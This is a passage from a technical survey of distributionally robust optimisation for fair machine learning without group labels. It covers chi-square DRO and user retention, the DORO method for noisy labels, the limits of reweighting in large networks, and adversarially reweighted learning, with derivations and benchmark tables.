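| Error rate | $\alpha$ | CVaR | Chi-square, radius $1/\alpha-1$ | Chi-square, radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

With the larger radius, the bound on worst-domain error is 0.91 for a classifier that is right 99% of the time, so it guarantees little. Hashimoto and colleagues still chose the chi-square ball because it is easy to optimise and, they report, did better in practice than balls based on other $f$-divergences.

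### The dual form and the training procedure

The definition of $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ involves a search over distributions, but an equivalent formula needs only a search over one number. Let $L$ be the loss on a random example. For any threshold $\eta$ and any $Q$ in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}_P\big[r\,(L-\eta)_+\big]\;\le\;\eta+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-\eta)_+^2\big]}.$$

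The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since $\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]$ is at most $1+\delta$ in the ball, the right side is at most

$$F(\theta;\eta)=\eta+\sqrt{1+\delta}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-\eta)_+^2\big]}.$$

Duchi and Namkoong prove that the lowest value of $F$ over all $\eta$ equals $R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta)$. With $\delta=1/\alpha-1$ the constant $\sqrt{1+\delta}$ is simply $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

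Papers give different constants for this bound. Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, so their radius $\rho$ corresponds to $\delta=2\rho$ in the notation above, and their constant is $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the ½ but use the constant for the version with it, $\sqrt{2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}$. At $\alpha=0.1$ this is 12.8, compared with 3.2 for $1/\sqrt\alpha$, so their upper bound on $R_{\max}$ is still valid but looser.

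As with CVaR, only examples with a loss above $\eta$ count. The square makes the weight of such an example in the gradient proportional to the excess of its loss over $\eta$. With $\eta=1$, examples with losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 have weights in the ratio 0 : 0.5 : 2. (Under CVaR, everything above the threshold counts equally.)

Training then requires only a small change to the usual procedure:

1. Fix a value of $\eta$.
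2. Find the parameters $\hat\theta_\eta$ that minimise the average of $(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+^2$ over the training data, by ordinary stochastic gradient descent.
3. Compute $F(\hat\theta_\eta;\eta)$.
4. Repeat with other values of $\eta$ and keep the model with the lowest $F$.

For a convex loss, the value in step 3 is a convex function of $\eta$, so a binary search finds the best threshold. Every $\eta$ gives a valid upper bound on the population's $R_{\max}$ if the expectations are exact, but a finite sample only gives estimates of them. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for a chi-square ball and under their conditions, the excess worst-case risk from this estimation shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples.

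The share $\alpha$ affects only the constant in $F$, which influences the choice of threshold $\eta$. For a given $\eta$, step 2 produces the same model whatever $\alpha$ is. An overly large constant therefore changes the trained model only if it changes which threshold is chosen.

### When the bound is close to the worst-domain risk

The bound is exact if everyone in a domain has the same loss. Suppose the correct answer is $-1$ for 90% of users and $1$ for the other 10%, and the loss is the absolute error. ERM returns $-1$, which gives the minority a loss of 2. At $\alpha=0.1$ the ball contains both groups' distributions, so $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ equals the larger of the two losses, and its minimum is at the fair estimate of 0. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate a version of this problem in which losses also vary a little within each group. In that version, the DRO estimate is close to 0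 and the bound is nearly tight.

The bound is loose if a domain with a low average risk contains a few people with very high losses. Suppose that everyone in a minority of 10% has a loss of 1. In the majority, people who make up 10% of the whole population have a loss of 3 and the others have 0. The majority's risk is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, so $R_{\max}=1$. But $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ at $\alpha=0.1$ is 3, because the ball contains a distribution consisting only of the high-loss members of the majority. Any threshold between 1 and 3 attains this value, and at such a threshold the minority drops out of the objective. Training would then target the high losses in the majority, even though the majority already had the lower average risk.

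The developer cannot distinguish these two situations using the losses alone. They also need some knowledge of the task, for instance that dialect is the main reason a speech recogniser fails on some users and not others.

### Keeping the shares from falling

A bound at one point in time is not enough in the retention model, because a domain whose share falls below $\alpha$ loses the guarantee. Hashimoto and colleagues give conditions under which this does not happen. Suppose that a domain currently has a share above $\alpha$ and also supplies more than a share $\alpha$ of new users. Let $\nu_{\max}$ be an upper limit on every domain's retention rate, and let the total number of users be at most $\sum_j b_j/(1-\nu_{\max})$. The domain's share then stays above $\alpha$ in the next round if its retention rate is at least

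$$1-\frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\,b_k}{\alpha\sum_j b_j}.$$

For example, suppose $\alpha=0.1$, $\nu_{\max}=0.9$, and the domain supplies 20% of new users. Its retention rate must then be at least 80%, which with $\nu(x)=1-x$ means an error rate of at most 20%. If the developer keeps $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ below that level in every round, no domain of this kind shrinks below 10%, whichever users belong to it. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice, because the retention function and the supply of new users are unknown. $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ may also stay too high even when the real domains are all served well.

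In the two-group example with squared loss, DRO restores stability. As long as both shares are at least $\alpha$, it returns 0 whatever the shares are, so both groups keep a risk of 1. An excess of one group over its balanced size then shrinks to 37% of its value in each round, instead of growing by 10% as it does under ERM. In a simulation in the paper with three groups, one group dominates in every stable outcome under ERM, while the only stable outcome under DRO has three equal groups.

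### A simulated classifier

A second simulation follows a classifier through 500 rounds. Two groups of points come from normal distributions with different centres. One straight boundary classifies both groups accurately, but the boundary that is best for one group is right on only half of the other. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 per round, and users leave at a rate equal to their group's error. The developer refits a logistic regression each round. For DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues set $\eta=0.95$, the best threshold for $\alpha=0.2$. At that value, an example affects the fit only if the model gives its correct class a probability below about 39%.

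ERM begins with similarly high accuracy on both groups. Small random differences then tilt the boundary towards one group, and in most runs accuracy on the other falls rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, that accuracy stays at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also varied the groups' shares directly, and DRO kept 75% accuracy on a group that made up 1% of the data. The theory does not guarantee this, since 1% is far below the assumed $\alpha$ of 20%. However, the task favours DRO because a single boundary suits both groups and the method only has to keep the model near it.

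### The autocomplete study

The test with people used tweets from a corpus in which earlier researchers had estimated each writer's demographic group. One group of tweets is in African-American English and the other is in what the paper calls Standard-American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained bigram models, which predict the next word from the current one, on 366,361 tweets. They set the proportion of African-American English to 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and trained one model with ERM and one with DRO at each proportion, for a total of ten autocomplete systems.

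Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then tried the systems. Each worker retyped ten tweets from one of the two groups by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, with a menu of suggested words. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Each combination of system and tweet group had 50 workers, for a total of 1,000.

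Hashimoto and colleagues estimated the retention rate at each of the five proportions from the yes answers, and used the ratings to measure risk. They fitted monotone curves through these points and used the curves in the retention equations to simulate how the user base would develop. For the minority group, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for Standard-American English fell slightly. The simulated number of minority users also rose, by a larger proportion, because a difference in retention compounds over the rounds.

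These results support the method less directly than the phrase "human evaluation" suggests. Hashimoto and colleagues assigned tweets to workers who did not belong to the two groups, and someone retyping an unfamiliar dialect may want different help from someone who writes in it every day. No worker actually stopped using a system. Each answered one hypothetical question after a task meant to take about ten minutes, and the rounds of leaving and retraining took place only in the simulation. The satisfaction question was about the whole task, including the clicking. With only 50 answers, an estimated retention rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065, although the fitted curves reduce this somewhat by combining neighbouring points.

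Under DRO, the minority group unexpectedly had higher satisfaction and retention than the majority. The workers' written comments suggest that this was because they valued the completion of slang more than the completion of common words. The training loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each word, not on how much people value the completion. A low $R_{\max}$ in the training loss therefore need not mean that the worst-served users are satisfied.

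### Whether badly served users leave

Disparity amplification requires that badly served users leave and that retraining on the remaining users then harms their group. Later theoretical work mostly assumes the first and derives the second. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) lets retention fall as a group's error rises, and finds that departures and retraining reinforce each other. In an example from *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), two groups start with 70% and 30% of the users, and repeated retraining ends with only the larger group left. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform where a new user replaces each user who leaves and is more likely to come from the currently larger group. One group falls from about half of the users to 8.9%. All three results assume their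 retention rules, so they do not show that real users follow them.

*Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022) provides some experimental evidence on whether unequal treatment makes people leave. In the experiment, 809 Mechanical Turk workers played small-business owners applying to a bank for loans. The game assigned each player to a red or a blue group and lasted up to ten rounds. An application cost 50 coins and an approved loan paid 100. One version of the bank's model treated the groups alike. Another approved 90% of red applicants with high credit scores but only 50% of comparable blue ones, and also favoured red applicants with low scores. Members of the disfavoured group left 0.69 rounds earlier on average than players who faced the even-handed model (p = 0.023).

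In a second experiment, Gemalmaz and Yin found that how long players stayed depended mainly on their own chances of getting a loan, and little on how the other group was treated. This agrees with the retention equation, in which $\nu$ depends only on a domain's own risk. But the players were responding to refusals rather than to errors as such. When the model grants a loan to an unqualified applicant, it makes an error that gives the applicant a reason to stay. The bank's model also never changed during the game, so the experiment did not test the retraining half of the loop.

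The equations also use the same retention function for every domain. Wenzel et al. (2023) give a reason to doubt this assumption. They asked 54 Black and 54 white participants to use what appeared to be a voice assistant. The researchers controlled its responses, and it got either 7.1% or 35.7% of its answers wrong. At the higher error rate, the average rating by Black participants fell from 5.30 to 4.46, while the rating by white participants did not change significantly. If users who give lower ratings are also more likely to leave, which the study did not measure, the same error rate would drive away more users from one group than from the other. Equal risks would then not be enough to keep each group's share of users stable.

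### Fairness and the limits of use

Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as an application of the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. Rawls argued that such an arrangement is stable because minorities have a reason to support it. The retention model represents this literally, since users who are served badly are more likely to leave. Objections to the principle also apply to the method, including that it is extremely averse to risk. In the two-group example with squared loss, the fair estimate gives everyone a loss of 1, and 63% of all users leave in every round. ERM eventually serves one group almost perfectly and has far more users in total. Whether the fair outcome is preferable depends on how much weight the worst-off group should have, and the mathematics can't determine that weight.

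Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method in high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. Because the bound can be loose, the people whom DRO treats as the minority may not be the demographic group that has suffered discrimination. A lender using DRO could lower the model's loss on a scattered set of unusual applicants but leave the gap between two ethnic groups unchanged, and could not detect this without domain labels. Outliers and wrongly recorded answers also have high losses, so DRO gives them extra weight too. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such data.

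## Recidivism, faces and comments: worst-tail training on noisy data

Wrong labels interfere with training on the highest losses. Suppose a model gives the true class of a photograph a probability of 99%. The loss is −ln 0.99, or 0.01, if the recorded label is correct, but −ln 0.01, or 4.6, if the annotator recorded the other class. If the model gives only 40% to the true class of a correctly labelled photograph from a small domain, the loss is 0.9. The mislabelled photograph therefore ranks higher in the tail, and its loss rises as the model gets better at the task.

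The tail can contain a much larger share of wrong labels than the full dataset. If 1% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up 10% of the worst tail at $\alpha=0.1$ and half of it at $\alpha=0.02$. The smaller the domain a developer wants to protect, the worse the problem becomes. The chi-square method adds to the problem by weighting each example by how far its loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the mislabelled photograph above has ten times the weight of the correctly labelled one.

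### Trimming and relabelling the COMPAS data

Zhai and colleagues tested this explanation on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. They trained a small neural network on data from 5,049 people to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years, using ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. The domains are the four overlapping race and sex groups described earlier. Both DRO methods had lower average and worst-domain accuracy than ERM, and their test accuracy fluctuated during training. The DRO losses fell steadily on both the training and the test data, so a failure to minimise the objective does not explain the fluctuations.

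They then trimmed the training set by training a model with ERM, removing the 200 people with the highest losses, and repeating the process with a new model on the remaining data. After five rounds, 4,049 people were left. Both DRO methods performed well and were stable on this smaller set. They then randomly flipped 20% of its labels. ERM lost a little accuracy, while the two DRO methods lost much more and became unstable again.

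Trimming alone doesn't establish the cause, because it removes everyone whom ERM fits badly. That can include people with correct records who behaved unusually, such as members of a small domain. Reoffending is hard to predict, and ERM classifies only 69% of the test set correctly, so many of the 1,000 removed records were probably correct. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers introduced known errors and changed nothing else.

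### Dropping the highest losses first

The method that Zhai and colleagues propose, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), assumes that the training data are a mixture of clean data and outliers:

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\tilde P,\qquad 0<\varepsilon<\tfrac12.$$

The outlier distribution $\tilde P$ can be anything, and the aim is a low worst-domain risk on the clean distribution $P$. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$, which should be no lower than the true share of outliers. Each training step then works as follows:

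1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and drop the highest $\varepsilon n$, rounded down to a whole number.
3. On the remaining examples, find the threshold $\eta$ that minimises the dual formula for CVaR or for chi-square DRO.
4. Keep that threshold fixed and take one gradient step on the model.

Suppose a batch of ten has losses 5.0, 4.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\alpha=0.5$, ordinary CVaR averages the five highest losses, which gives 12.6/5 = 2.52. With the same $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, DORO drops the two highest losses, 5.0 and 4.0, and averages the four highest of the remaining eight, which gives (1.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 1.05. The dual formula with $\eta=0.6$ gives the same value, since 0.6 + 2 × (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2)/8 = 1.05.

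The two examples with the highest losses get 20% of the gradient weight under ERM, 40% under CVaR and 58% under chi-square DRO (with radius 1). DORO reduces this to zero, so the model doesn't train on them, whether each is mislabelled or a correctly labelled person from a small domain. DORO uses new losses for each batch, so an example it dropped earlier can return once its loss has fallen.

### What the trimming guarantees

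The theory concerns the whole population rather than one batch. The DORO risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$, is the lowest CVaR on any distribution that could be the clean part of $P_{\text{train}}$. Removing the $\varepsilon$ share with the highest loss gives this minimum. The true clean distribution is one of the candidates, so the DORO risk is never higher than the CVaR on clean data.

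It cannot be far below either. Any two candidates for the clean part share most of their probability mass, and the probabilities they give to an event differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. If the mean squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$, Zhai and colleagues' proof gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}(\theta;P_{\text{train}})\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)\le\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}(\theta;P_{\text{train}})+\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

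The model with the lowest DORO risk therefore has a clean CVaR that exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the last term. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, this term is 2.0, and dividing $\varepsilon$ by four halves it. The excess shrinks faster with $\varepsilon$ when the loss has thinner tails. If the mean fourth power of the loss is bounded, the excess shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR, but only to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-square DRO.

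A second theorem bounds the worst-domain risk itself:

$$R_{\max}(\theta;P)\le\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}(\theta;P_{\text{train}}),\ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest domain. This is informative only when outliers are much rarer than the smallest domain. A domain with share $\alpha$ has a mean squared loss of at most $\sigma^2/\alpha$, so its risk is at most $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$ for any model, however the developer trained it. The theorem improves on this only if $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is below $\alpha/9$. For a smallest domain of 10%, that means outliers of about 1.1% or less.

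The guarantees also assume an exact minimiser, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge is generally difficult to find for neural networks. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the way they remove outliers at each descent step as a heuristic.

### One dataset, two possible clean distributions

No algorithm can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. The proof uses two models. Model A has a loss of 0 on 99% of the training distribution and 10 on the other 1%. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. Let $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The training distribution can then arise in two ways. The 1% may be genuine, with the outliers distributed identically to the clean data, or it may be the outliers, with the other 99% being the clean data.

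| Clean data | CVaR of model A | CVaR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All but the 1% with high loss | 0 | 0.5 |

Model B is better in the first case and model A in the second. The training distribution is the same in both, so whichever model a learning algorithm picks, that model's CVaR is 0.5 too high in one of the cases, and more data would not help. Ordinary CVaR training picks B, and DORO picks A.

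In general, the unavoidable error in this construction is $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/(2\alpha)$, which shrinks with $\varepsilon$ at the same rate as the upper bound. The problem is similar to that of missing domain labels, because one cannot tell from the losses whether the hardest examples are people whom the model serves badly or mistakes in the records. DORO requires the developer to supply that information by choosing $\varepsilon$.

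### Accuracy on the three datasets

The table shows average accuracy, then worst-domain accuracy, in per cent. CelebA and CivilComments each have sixteen domains here. Zhai and colleagues picked the best training epoch (one pass through the data) with a domain-labelled validation set, and searched for the $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ with the highest worst-domain accuracy.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
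|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, CVaR raises worst-domain accuracy by 12.5 points over ERM but lowers average accuracy by 12.2. CVaR-DORO raises worst-domain accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers average accuracy by only 2.1. The evidence for the chi-square version is weaker. Trimming raises its worst-domain accuracy on CelebA by 0.6 points, far less than the uncertainty over ten runs (about 3 points for the untrimmed method), and lowers its average accuracy by 1.7 points. The paper's claim that DORO improves both accuracies on all datasets is therefore not quite right. On COMPAS there is little to gain, since ERM's worst-domain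 accuracy is only half a point below its average.

DORO also made CVaR training on CelebA steadier, though less steady than ERM. The standard deviation of worst-domain accuracy across epochs was 21.5 points with CVaR, 16.8 with CVaR-DORO and 8.6 with ERM. When accuracy varies this much, the result depends heavily on the epoch at which the developer stops training.

The number of examples DORO drops varies greatly between datasets. With the best settings for CVaR-DORO, it drops 25 of the 128 people in each COMPAS batch, but only one of the 128 comments in a CivilComments batch and two of the 400 photographs in a CelebA batch. When Zhai and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ on CelebA at $\alpha=0.2$, worst-domain accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell at higher values. They conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. The fall is easy to understand, because at $\varepsilon=0.01$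 DORO drops four photographs per batch, and an average batch contains only 3.4 blond men, the smallest domain.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that need domain labels only in the validation data and reach worst-domain accuracies of 89% to 90% on CelebA. Those figures use the usual four domains, so they are not directly comparable with the ones in the table.

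### The best alpha is not a domain size

The upper bounds on $R_{\max}$ suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest domain, which is just over 0.008 on CelebA. But when Zhai and colleagues varied $\alpha$ with $\varepsilon=0.01$, both versions of DORO had their highest worst-domain accuracy at $\alpha=0.25$, about thirty times that share. For CVaR without trimming, the best value was 0.1.

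Small values of $\alpha$ have two practical disadvantages that the bounds leave out. At $\alpha=0.008$, CVaR uses about three of the 400 photographs in a batch, compared with 100 at $\alpha=0.25$, so the gradient is very noisy. If 0.5% of the photographs are mislabelled, they could also fill more than half of the worst 0.8%, but at most 2% of the worst 25%.

With $\alpha=0.25$, however, the bound no longer covers the smallest domains. ERM has an average error of 5% on CelebA, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 20% on any domain that makes up at least a quarter of the population, but the worst of the sixteen domains has an error of 46%. The best $\alpha$ in such an experiment is therefore a setting that controls how strongly training concentrates on hard examples, not an estimate of the smallest domain's size. The experiment showed a gain for blond men, but the bound does not guarantee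 it.

### Later work on noisy labels

Label noise also harms group DRO, which uses domain labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of training labels at random, its worst-domain accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA. When a domain combines the recorded class with the background, a wrong class label also puts the image in the wrong domain. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land and roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Flipping 10% of the labels would leave about 50 of those waterbirds in their domain and add about 350 landbirds to it.

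Their own method replaces losses with a measure of similarity based on optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another by moving probability mass the least total distance. They build a target distribution from validation examples of the minority domains, such as waterbirds on land. Within each recorded class, they calculate how much extra weight on a training image would increase the distance between the training data and the target, and give more weight to images with low values. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" does not look like the target's waterbirds, so it gets little weight. At 30% noise, the method reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA.

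Wrong labels can also cluster in the minority domains. Jo and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in those domains from 10% to 60%. On Waterbirds, an earlier method that corrects each label by looking at similar examples fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, plausibly because most of the similar examples then had wrong labels too. Jo and colleagues' method still reached 78.3% when 60% of the minority-domain labels were wrong.

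This robustness requires a validation set with correct class and domain labels. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also requires one. Its worst-domain accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels in the data to be reweighted were wrong, and almost all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. In the oblivious setting nobody has such a validation set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does not use one. It defines the ambiguity set by how far the losses of the available decisions may differ between a candidate distribution and a reference distribution estimated from the data, and its framework covers outliers. Its experiments are on inventory management and regression, so they do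 not measure worst-domain accuracy.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a contrary result. It trains several image classifiers, giving extra weight to the highest losses in each batch. With 10% or 20% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this did better than giving extra weight to random examples or to none. The proposed explanation is that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while underrepresented examples have consistently high losses and so are selected more regularly. The COMPAS results contradict this as a general rule. The CIFAR-10 test also concerned data from outside the training distribution, which is a different goal from accuracy on a small domain within it.

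### When the weights stop mattering

A second obstacle arises even if every label is correct. A large network can fit all its training examples, and it may then reach the same solution whatever weights the examples had. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reported that the effect of fixed weights fades over the epochs when networks train without regularisation. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO. At step $t$ their general method minimises

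$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\,\ell(\theta;z_i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}=1.$$

ERM is the case in which every weight is $1/n$.

Suppose a linear model with squared loss has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The first has input (1, 0, 0) and correct answer 1, and the second has input (0, 1, 0) and correct answer 2. Each gradient step adds multiples of the two inputs to the parameters, so the third parameter never changes, and (1, 2, 0) is the only reachable point that fits both examples. If the examples have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the step size is 1, the parameters after one step are (0.9, 0.2, 0). With equal weights they are (0.5, 1, 0). After fifty steps both runs are within about 0.01 of (1, 2, 0), so the weights change the speed and path of training but not the point it converges to.

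The general theorem for linear regression requires more parameters than examples, linearly independent inputs and a training loss that goes to zero. Gradient descent with small enough steps brings the loss to zero if every example's weight converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to fully connected neural networks with extremely wide layers. Such networks behave almost like linear models during training, and the gap between the weighted model's predictions and ERM's vanishes as the width grows.

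Classification differs because the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters of a linear model grow without limit. Their direction still approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, and that classifier does not depend on the weights. For very wide networks, the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow, so the classification theorem covers only networks with a penalty on large parameters, and real networks are not infinitely wide.

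CVaR may not meet the condition that the weights settle at positive values, because at each step it gives zero weight to every example below the threshold. If it still brings all training losses to zero, the linear regression result applies. The result need not apply to DORO at all. A mislabelled example that always stays among the highest losses never affects the model, which is equivalent to deleting it, and the common endpoint depends on which examples are in the training set. In the doctoral thesis *Contextures*, which reviews both obstacles, Zhai (2025) accordingly names three ways to make the models differ: very strong regularisation, early stopping and altering the training set.

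Regularisation has to be strong enough to worsen the training fit. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network with a penalty on the parameters still has a training risk below some small value $\tau$, its regression predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\tau$. They illustrate this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a small penalty, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. With a penalty a hundred times larger, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed. Similarly, in Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiment, group DRO did no better than ERM until a strong penalty prevented a perfect fit.

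Early stopping is the other common reply, since the theorems describe training that continues indefinitely. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) cites evidence that weights can help in early iterations although their effect disappears at convergence. Early stopping can also help without weights. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that a classifier can reach low excess error from polynomially many examples if training stops early, but needs exponentially many if it fits the training set perfectly. The CelebA gains of CVaR and DORO are compatible with the theorem because the researchers kept the best of 30 epochs and also penalised large parameters.

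Zhai and colleagues reply that early stopping works on some easy tasks, but that methods of this kind still did not significantly improve on ERM in benchmark studies of real applications. They suggest more training data, a better starting point from pretraining, or a different loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls polynomially as the margin grows. Under the logistic loss, giving an example ten times the weight raises its margin by only about ln 10, or 2.3, which becomes negligible once margins are large. Under a polynomial loss, the same weight changes the ratio between the margins, so its effect persists as they grow. In tests on part of CelebA, this loss achieved the highest mean accuracy when combined with squared weights and early stopping. The developer knew which examples to upweight in those tests, but a method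 in the oblivious setting has to find them.

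## Income and law-school data: restricting domains to what the features reveal

Mislabelled examples can fill the worst tail because the methods described so far let a domain be any large enough set of examples, even one whose members share only a high loss. Real domains usually differ in their features. Speakers of a dialect use particular words, and in a segregated city the postcode is a clue to race. Requiring a simple rule on the recorded features to define each domain makes the ambiguity set much smaller. Ten people form 1,023 non-empty sets, but three yes-or-no features define at most 27 sets such as "women under 40 who live in a city", since a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore each feature.

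### A learner and an adversary

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, build this restriction into training. They call a domain computationally identifiable if some function in a chosen family outputs 1 for exactly the examples in the domain. The function may use the features $x$ and the class label $y$. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains two models together. The learner $h_\theta$ does the actual task. The adversary $f_\phi(x,y)$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each of the $n$ examples, which determines the example's weight:

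$$\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

If the adversary outputs 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 for four examples, their weights are 4.2, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.2. No weight falls below 1, so every example still contributes to training, and the weights always average 2. The two models then play a game:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

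Training alternates between a gradient step for the learner, which lowers the weighted loss with the weights fixed, and a step for the adversary, which raises that loss with the learner fixed. Only the learner is needed once training ends.

Substituting the weights and dividing by $n$ turns the game's objective into the average loss plus a second mean loss in which each example is weighted in proportion to $f_\phi$. If $f_\phi$ were 1 on some set and 0 elsewhere, this would be the average risk plus the risk on that set. The adversary is therefore trained to find the identifiable set with the highest risk. ARL limits the possible sets through the choice of adversary, whereas CVaR uses a parameter $\alpha$ for the smallest domain size.

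A more powerful adversary can pick out finer sets, but Lahoti and colleagues warn that it may overfit to outliers. At the extreme, it could put all its weight on a single example, and the second term would equal the highest loss in the dataset. On the small datasets in their experiments, a linear adversary worked best, paired with a learner with two hidden layers.

### Tests on three datasets

The Adult dataset contains 40,701 US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. LSAC contains 27,479 law-school records, used to predict who passes the bar exam. The third dataset, COMPAS, covers 7,215 people in this version. Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the data and used them only to calculate the final results for eight overlapping domains (White, Black, Male, Female and the four combinations). They chose all of ARL's settings by overall performance,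 so its results, unlike DORO's, don't depend on a domain-labelled validation set.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The table shows overall AUC, then the lowest AUC in any domain, averaged over ten runs. The DRO row gives results for the chi-square method of Hashimoto and colleagues, with the threshold $\eta$ tuned for overall AUC.

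| Method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.748 / 0.674 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.899 / 0.869 | 0.709 / 0.683 | 0.699 / 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.907 / 0.881 | 0.823 / 0.798 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

ARL raises the lowest domain AUC by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, but lowers it by 1.6 on COMPAS. On Adult, the AUC for Black women, the smallest domain, rises from 0.875 to 0.942. But white men have the lowest AUC under ARL, and theirs rises only from 0.879 to 0.881.

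The weak results for DRO on LSAC are surprising, because with $\eta=0$ the method minimises the average squared loss, which should rank people nearly as well as ERM does. Some of the deficit may therefore come from the range of thresholds tried or from the optimisation, rather than from the ambiguity set.

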